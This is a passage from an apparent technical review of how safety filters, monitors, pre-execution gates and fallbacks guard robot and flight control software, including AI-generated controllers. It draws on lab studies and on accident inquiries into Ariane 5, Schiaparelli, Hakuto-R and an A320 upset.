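Stopping can be dangerous on the ground too. A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. If the motors lose power, a robot arm may drop its load and a humanoid may fall over. As with the cart, the engineer has to work out which states allow a safe response for each machine and how long that response takes.

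### Changing the command instead of replacing it

Switching from full acceleration to full braking is abrupt, and a machine that does it often may get little done. A safety filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one the program requested:

minimise |u_actual − u_requested|, such that the next state is still recoverable.

In the earlier example, the cart was moving at 2 m/s with 1.25 m left, and the controller monitor switched from acceleration to full braking. A filter would instead reduce the acceleration from 1 m/s² to about 0.47 m/s², which leaves the cart just enough room to stop after the cycle.

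If the model is right, both responses are safe, and the filter interferes less. But the filter lets the cart get closer to the edge of the recoverable set, which leaves less room for model error. If the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the cart hits the wall in both cases, at 0.5 m/s with the switch and at about 1 m/s with the filter.

Plain limits on speed, force or workspace are simpler still, because they apply the same bound in every situation. A speed limit of 1 m/s would reduce the energy of the cart's impact with the wall to a quarter of that at 2 m/s, but would not prevent the collision. Also applying the brakes at a fixed boundary 0.35 m from the wall would prevent it, since the cart could travel 0.1 m before the next check and another 0.25 m while stopping. A boundary at 0.45 m would also allow for the worn brakes. However, the speed limit would keep the cart at half speed even in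 the middle of an empty room.

### Turning written rules into checks

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to translate laboratory safety rules written for people into monitors. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a record that lists the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response (blocking the action). Ordinary code then checks each command against the records, so no language model runs in the control loop.

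The team tested the monitors on 14 simulated tasks with a neural controller. The safety layer changed at most 0.42% of the commands, and the robot completed each task at least as often with the layer as without it. The layer logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per run, but it could log only those it recognised, and there is no matching count for the robot without the layer. Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of translating the rules and found unsafe events in 39.5% of runs with one and 23.8% with the other, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of adding the safety layer.

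Tests on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, show more clearly what the monitors miss. With rules that people had labelled correctly, the monitors caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios. The other 16 needed kinds of monitor that the system didn't have, such as one that tracks the heat from a chemical reaction. With automatically translated rules, the monitors caught 41 unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 safe ones. In all these tests, the simulator supplied data on what each container held, which a real robot would have to get from labels, records or sensors.

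The team also measured how much each part of the system contributed. They used a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and a separate checker counted violations.

| Safety layer | Violations per run | Collisions per run | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Action filter only (workspace, joint and speed limits) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| All parts, including the chemistry rules | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% |

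Most of the improvement came from the action filter, which needs no knowledge of chemistry. Its design borrows from safety filters, but it does not calculate the closest safe command and offers no guarantee. The full system still averaged one collision every two runs.

*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model write checks for each step of a task. If a robot is carrying a lobster in a pan, the model lists conditions such as keeping the pan level and the lobster in it. Other software reduces the relevant objects to a few 3D points and tracks them, and the model writes code that tests the positions of those points. If the pan tilts by more than 15 degrees, for example, the code returns a failure, and the robot stops and plans again. Under severe disturbances, the method had a 28.7% higher success rate than the baselines and took 31.8% less time.

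Like other monitors, the generated code misses any problem its conditions don't cover, such as a hot handle touching a cable. The tolerance may also be wrong for the pan's contents, since an angle that is safe when the pan holds a lobster can spill soup. If the tracking software loses a point or attaches it to another object, even correct code tests the wrong position.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

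Some systems try to stop a dangerous command before any code runs. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SafeGate. A language model lists the hazards in a command such as carrying hot coffee to a child, and matches them to human-written templates. Fixed rules then determine whether SafeGate authorizes the command, rejects it or asks the user for more information.

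In SafeGate, an authorized command comes with a contract, which contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate halt. After a planner proposes a series of actions, SafeGate works out the state each action should produce and uses the constraint solver Z3 to check those states against the contract. During execution, a monitor checks the same conditions against the observed scene.

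In a test on written commands, SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o alone also authorized no unsafe commands, but it authorized only 43 of the safe ones. By the 3/n rule, SafeGate's true rate of authorizing unsafe commands could be as high as about 3%. This test covered only the decision to authorize or block a command, not the solver or the monitor. In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 commands it received, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same. Obi and colleagues also ran the whole system on a physical robot but give no success or failure rates.

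The solver's check assumes each action has its intended effect. If the plan has the robot put a cup on the table, the check treats the cup as being on the table in the next state, even if the real cup would slip. The monitor can detect the slip if it observes the cup, but after any violation it rejects all further actions, so a robot holding a hot pan over someone's lap would keep holding it there.

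*SAGE* (2026) makes a narrower check before each step, such as whether the robot has located an object before trying to pick it up. It blocked 206 actions that failed the check across 38 tasks and four language models. In a separate benchmark, the same check made more plans valid but did not make them better at achieving the intended goal.

Checks before execution also miss problems that develop later. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this in 1,000 simulated trials in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions before execution, and other methods with advance checks did about as well. But when conditions drifted during execution, those methods detected none of the resulting violations. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3% of them and reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

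### Approving changes in a simulator

A controller may also need new settings after deployment. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to retune a production line that winds thin film between rollers. Each proposed change must pass three tests in simulation: the motor commands stay within limits on size and rate of change, performance improves, and the film's tension and speed stay close to their targets when the simulator's parameters vary.

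Two rounds of changes reduced the typical error in tension from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard advanced controller. But the "real" production line in this experiment was a second simulation with different parameters, and hardware tests are still to come. Results on hardware could differ, since the starting controller's error rose from 0.38 newtons in the simulator used to design it to 2.36 in the second simulation.

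The same simulator is used to design the controller and to approve changes to it, so its errors affect both steps. In this experiment, the simulated friction was a third too low, so varying the parameters by 10% would not have covered the true value.

### Keeping the control loop on time

A fallback's safety guarantee also depends on timing. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the fallback and the decision module run in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops them, the guarantee no longer holds. A cart moving at 2 m/s travels a metre while its decision module hangs for half a second. Some designs therefore put the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip.

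Coding agents make this harder, because they take seconds to write code that may have to run a thousand times a second. *LITHE* (Lim and Clites, 2026) separates the two jobs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer with four processor cores. One core runs only the control loop, in C++, at 1,000 cycles per second. Another runs a slower Python process that sends targets to the loop and requests new control code.

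The computer takes a few seconds to compile and load new code in the background. The control loop then switches to it between two cycles by changing a single pointer, which is called hot-swapping. Quantities such as the accumulated error stay in shared memory, so the new controller can continue from the old one's values and the arm doesn't jerk. In five-minute stress tests, the loop never took more than about 0.1 ms of its 1 ms cycle to send a command, even when other programs overloaded the computer.

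Lim and Clites tried this on a one-joint motorised arm carrying an unknown load. A language model on another computer wrote two controllers to measure the load and then a third that compensated for gravity. The control loop swapped in all three without missing a cycle. The typical tracking error fell from 72 degrees to 43, and later to 19.

The researchers then froze the Python process for 1.5 seconds while gravity was pulling hardest on the arm. The loop kept running for about 1,500 cycles with the last target it had received, and the arm held its load. This shows that control can continue when the source of new code stops, but not that the new code is safe. A controller with the wrong sign in its gravity term would also run on time, but it would drive the arm downwards.

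Lim and Clites warn that their system does not guarantee its timing and still depends on Linux. For work near people, they recommend a hardware watchdog, a separate circuit that limits the motors if the operating system fails. They also recommend hardware limits on torque and speed for control code without a stability proof. Each hot-swapped program would need its own hardware trials.

### What a false alarm costs

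A cautious monitor also interrupts runs that would have succeeded. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with neural controllers on simulated robot tasks. They saved the complete state of the simulator and controller at regular points in each run, then restarted from those points 128,340 times. The controller continued immediately in some restarts, while in others the robot first backed away in a scripted movement, opening its gripper if necessary.

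The restarts show when a run was still recoverable, meaning that the task had at least an even chance of success. Of one controller's 66 failed runs, only 14 were recoverable at any point by continuing, compared with 33 by backing away. In those 33, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor for lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average, usually too late to save the attempt.

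A late alarm can still save time if the robot stops and starts again. The team counted costs in resets, and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset. A failed run lasts 220 steps and needs a reset afterwards in any case, so a perfect detector that stopped it at the first step would save about 0.23 of a reset. A false alarm costs about 1.30, for an unnecessary reset and a new attempt. The highest affordable false-alarm rate is then

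f* = p/(1 − p) × (saving per failure)/(cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail. With p = 13.7%, f* is 2.8%. Depending on when the false alarms occur, the limit is between 2.8% and 3.3% for this controller, and between 2.0% and 2.4% for another.

The real monitor missed some failures and detected the rest late, so it would have been better than no monitor only if it raised false alarms in fewer than 1.01% of otherwise successful runs. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than having no monitor. Responding to alarms by backing away instead of resetting made false alarms much less harmful, but none of the monitors clearly beat doing nothing on the two main tests. When the controllers were weakened so that they failed more often, one monitor's benefits outweighed its drawbacks in three of six tests.

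These limits apply to failures that waste time but do no damage, since every failure in the study was a timeout. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and a perfect detector prevented that damage, the same calculation would allow false alarms in about 56% of otherwise successful runs. LabGuard's monitors flagged 7 of 30 safe scenarios, which would be far too many if the only risk were a slow experiment, but might be acceptable if the risk were releasing chlorine gas by mixing acid with bleach.

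### When the check and the controller share a sensor

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex system for drones that sends the same sensor data to the main controller and the fallback. If the altitude reading is 10 m too high, the main controller may fly the drone too low, and the fallback will do the same if it takes over. A decision module that uses that reading will not detect the error, so it will not switch to the fallback.

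Suppose a program issues a dangerous command in one run in 100, and its monitor misses one dangerous command in 100. If these errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through in one run in 10,000. But if one run in 1,000 has a sensor fault that causes both errors, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Improving the monitor's code can prevent at most one of those 11.

A controller and its checks can also fail together because they share software. In Code-as-Monitor, the same language model sets the robot's next goal, lists the conditions to monitor and writes the code that checks them, using the same two cameras. If the model mistakes a glass lid for an empty pan, the goal and the check may both be wrong.

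A separate sensor for the monitor reduces this risk, especially if it works on a different principle. The cart could compare readings from two distance sensors and brake whenever they differ by more than the sensors' known errors, without determining which one is right. Two laser sensors might both miss a glass wall, though, while an ultrasonic sensor would detect it.

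## Accident reports and field use of readable control software

The evidence so far comes mostly from tests that researchers designed. Accident investigations show how readable control code behaved in real operation. Three of the cases below come from spaceflight and one from an airliner. As far as the investigations show, people wrote all of this code without program search or a coding agent.

### Ariane 5: an old routine on a new trajectory

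The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that measured the rocket's movement, ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a routine that aligned the sensors before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed engineers to restart an interrupted countdown quickly on earlier Ariane rockets.

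One line of the routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

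That was true on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. An earlier plan had included the real units, but the team dropped it in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

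Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after engine ignition, the value became too large to convert, and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

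### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Its radar measured the distance to the ground, and its software used the lander's estimated tilt to convert this distance into an altitude. Greatly simplified, the code worked like this:

```
altitude = radar_range * cos(tilt)
if altitude < release_altitude:
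    release_parachute()
```

The software estimated the tilt by adding up the rotation rates from the lander's gyroscopes. If the lander turned too fast for the sensor to measure, the sensor raised a flag, and the software assumed the highest measurable rate until the flag cleared.

In *ExoMars 2016* (2017), Tolker-Nielsen, who chaired the inquiry, reports that engineers believed the flag would clear after 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured this when the team accepted the sensor. The simulator's parachute model also left out the way the canopy's open area pulses at supersonic speed, so it predicted gentler swinging. Engineers could not feed motion to the sensor on the test bench, so they ran the closed-loop tests without the real unit, as had also happened with Ariane 5.

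Over Mars, the lander swung harder than predicted, and the flag stayed up for much longer than 15 milliseconds. The tilt estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down. Simulations before the flight had shown that the lander could rotate at 150 degrees per second, but at that rate 15 milliseconds would add only about 2 degrees. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar range of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km.

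The software detected that the radar readings did not match its other measurements. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it and nobody had programmed the software to check the tilt. The software calculated a negative altitude, which is below any release altitude, so it released the parachute. It then fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off about 3.7 km above the ground. The lander hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

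### Hakuto-R: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023. The lander's software compared each measured altitude with its own estimate and rejected any reading that differed too much. ispace (2023) explains that engineers added this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

The filter therefore treated a large discrepancy as a sign of a faulty sensor. That may have been reasonable for the original landing site, but ispace chose a new one after completing its critical design review in February 2021. As Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129*, the new site was inside Atlas crater, so the lander had to cross the crater's rim. ispace concedes that its landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route.

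When the lander passed over the rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but the software rejected it and ignored the sensor from then on. When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the ground. It had slowed to less than 1 m/s and continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. This account comes from the company, not an independent inquiry.

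### Airbus A320: data that may have changed by itself

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command and lost about 100 feet of altitude. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' record as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Suspicion fell on L104, a recent software version for the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the update was supposed to protect against loss of control.

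Airbus's assumptions when it tested L104 are not public. If the suspicion is right, the assumption that failed is that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. Most software depends on this assumption.

In November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to an Airbus alert quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the vulnerability affects ELAC hardware running L104. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory or a processor. Daniels, an engineer with decades of experience in safety-critical software, guesses that L104 added a function that no second channel checked, and that it kept no spare copies of critical data.

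The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The order affected some 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls the malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It describes the worst case as an elevator movement strong enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

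### Which checks could have caught the faults

| Case | Premise that failed | Most promising check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range | Closed-loop test with the real inertial unit | An identical unit with the same fault |
| Schiaparelli | The estimated tilt is right | Monitor for impossible altitudes | None |
| Hakuto-R | A sudden change in altitude means a broken sensor | Simulation of the new route | The software's own estimate, which was wrong |
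| A320 (suspected) | Stored data changes only when the program changes it | Comparison of spare copies | Autopilot and other flight computers |

Reading the code might have been enough to expose the Schiaparelli fault, since a careful reader could ask why nothing rejects a negative altitude. The unprotected conversion on Ariane 5 was also visible in the code, but it was dangerous only on the new trajectory. Several organisations had agreed to leave it unprotected, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no justification for this in the source code. The Board recommended that reviewers list every implicit assumption about values from the equipment and check each one against the equipment's limits.

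Better simulation would have helped in at least two cases. After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers ran the inertial unit's software with the actual flight trajectory and reproduced the failure. NASA engineers simulated Schiaparelli's descent with a more detailed parachute model, and in many runs the lander turned too fast for its sensor to measure. The simulations for Ariane 5 and Hakuto-R lacked the planned trajectory and the planned route, respectively, although the teams had both before launch. A parachute opening at twice the speed of sound is much harder to model. For such cases, Tolker-Nielsen recommends simulating the worst plausible combination of conditions as well as random ones. A simulator would have to flip bits deliberately to expose the suspected A320 fault.

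A proof that the Ariane conversion never overflows would need to assume an upper limit on horizontal velocity. With Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have succeeded but would not have applied to Ariane 5. It would have helped mainly by making someone write the limit down, so that an engineer could compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory. Schiaparelli's 15 milliseconds is a similar assumption. An ordinary proof about code would not cover the A320 fault, because such proofs assume that the memory and processor work as specified.

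In all three space missions, the software detected a problem, but its response made things worse or did not help. Ariane 5's inertial units shut down, Schiaparelli's software combined a good radar reading with a bad tilt, and Hakuto-R's software rejected a good reading. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several checks that would have caught Schiaparelli's error, including one that rejects any negative altitude and another that rejects a change from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. The first is safe over any terrain. A broader version of the second that rejected every sudden change would have the same weakness as Hakuto-R's filter, because the distance to the ground can suddenly change by 3 km at the edge of a crater. A monitor's threshold therefore depends on an assumption about the surroundings, and engineers have to check it again when the route changes.

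The fallbacks had similar weaknesses. Ariane 5's backup protected against a random hardware failure but not a fault in the software that both units shared. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board would have preferred the units to keep sending their best estimate. Schiaparelli had no alternative landing mode, although the inquiry concluded that it could have landed by using the radar to work out its tilt. On the A320, the autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the dive within about five seconds. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the dive probably began during a switchover between two ELACs. If so, the handover to a backup may have contributed to the upset.

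### What carries over to synthesized programs

Reusing a skill from a coding agent's library carries the same risk as reusing Ariane 4's alignment routine, and the skill may be even more likely to lack safeguards against rare conditions. An agent practising in Schiaparelli's simulator might never have encountered a negative altitude, in which case no failed run would have prompted it to add a check for one.

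Some of the human causes of these accidents have no direct equivalent in program search. The Ariane partners decided jointly, at several contractual levels, which variables to protect, and Schiaparelli's inquiry attributed part of the failure to the management of subcontractors. But investigators could ask the Ariane engineers why they had left three variables unprotected. If a program search leaves out a check, the only reason may be that the program scored well without it, so investigators would have little evidence to explain the omission unless the tool kept records.

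A synthesized program could also be easier to keep up to date. ispace moved its landing site after the critical design review. A coding agent could redevelop and retest the program for a new route with little extra work, as long as someone had added the crater rim to the simulator.

### Faults in drone software

The open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, which fly many kinds of drone, provide a much larger sample of faults than accident reports do. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues asked how many of ArduPilot's past bugs could have been found in simulation. They filtered 29,081 code changes by keyword, then two people judged each remaining candidate and a third settled disagreements. This left 228 bug fixes.

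Only ten of the bugs needed specific physical hardware to appear, and most bugs needed neither a particular environment nor simultaneous events. This surprised the researchers, who had expected most real bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. However, many bugs appeared only with certain settings or kinds of input, so testing one standard configuration would miss them.

This does not mean that simulation would reveal 96% of failures on hardware, because the sample contains only faults that someone noticed and fixed by changing the code. If a drone crashes because its real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the owner may replace the motors instead, and the crash would not appear in the sample. Timperley and colleagues also limited the sample to code for particular types of vehicle, leaving out fixes to the libraries that all the types share. Finally, reproducing a known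 bug is easier than finding an unknown one, because the tester already knows which commands and settings trigger it.

Faults in handling sensor readings are particularly dangerous. According to *Avis* (2021), they made up 20% of the reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 but 40% of those that caused a crash, so a sensor bug was about 2.7 times as likely to cause a crash as any other reported bug. At the time, neither project had adopted tools for rigorous fault injection (causing failures on purpose to see how the software responds). *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* adds that the projects' records understate how often sensor bugs occur and how much harm they do. Other faults involve limits and hardware assumptions, as in the accident cases. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a study that sorted 569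 issues in the two autopilots into categories, including incorrect parameter limits and mismatches between software and hardware.

Simulation can still reveal faults in control software after years of use and testing. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, built a system in which one AI agent reads code and suggests possible logic flaws, a second writes and runs simulator tests for them, and a third checks the logs. The system found 105 previously unknown flaws in ArduPilot and PX4, which the researchers confirmed by hand.

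PX4 can mishandle waypoints whose height is measured from the drone's home position. Suppose home is 100 m above sea level and a waypoint is 50 m higher, so the drone flies to 150 m. If the operator changes the home altitude to 120 m during the flight, the drone still flies to 150 m, but the code that checks whether it has arrived now uses 170 m. The drone never registers the waypoint as reached and circles there indefinitely. The fault comes from the timing of the two pieces of code, each of which looks sensible by itself.

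Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find this flaw by reading the code. GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces of code. None of the four models found it when given the full source files, and they reported simpler problems such as integer overflow instead. Human or AI reviewers of a long synthesized program may therefore benefit from extracting all the code that one command affects and reviewing it separately.

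### A route on Mars that an AI planned

AI-written instructions have also worked in the field. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m across Mars along routes planned largely by Anthropic's language model Claude. In *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly, so a mistake in the plan can't be corrected from Earth in time.

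According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude planned the rover's path from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It joined ten-metre segments together, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for compatibility with the flight software and for hazards along the route.

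Human drivers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, photographs from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly than the images Claude had seen, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. A simulation based on the same orbital data could easily have missed the ripples. Sand is a serious hazard. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

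The outcome shows that AI-written commands can work on a distant machine after thorough checks, but it is only modest evidence about synthesized controllers. Claude chose the waypoints, and the rover's existing navigation system steered around obstacles between them. The drivers changed the plan, so nobody knows whether the original would have worked. Two successes in two attempts are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%.

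### Why accident cases cannot give a failure rate

Investigators study accidents in detail, while most uneventful operation leaves no public report. The cases therefore show how readable code can fail, but not how often it does. Suppose 990 machines run reviewed code and 10 run unreviewed code. If nine of the first group and one of the second have accidents, 90% of the accidents will involve reviewed code. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that review is useless, even though the accident rate is 0.9% with review and 10% without.

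Missions can also succeed despite the same fault. Ariane 4 flew with the unprotected conversion and never had this failure. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if Schiaparelli's flag had cleared after 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded. Engineers would then probably never have identified the poor parachute model or the missing altitude checks, and they might have repeated both mistakes on the next mission with more confidence.

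Public accounts also cover some machines more than others. A lost spacecraft usually leads to an inquiry, and its telemetry gives investigators a detailed record. A warehouse robot that drops a box is unlikely to get the same attention. Announcements, by contrast, are biased towards successes, because organisations have more reason to publicise a first AI-planned drive on Mars than an abandoned trial.

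Estimating a rate requires counting hours of operation and near misses as well as accidents. Daniels, who helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, gives that software as an example. It kept three copies of all critical data. If radiation corrupted one, the software restored it from the others and recorded the event in permanent memory. Every flight therefore added evidence, even when the crew noticed nothing. Daniels does not know the totals but suspects that such corruption happens quite often at cruising altitude.
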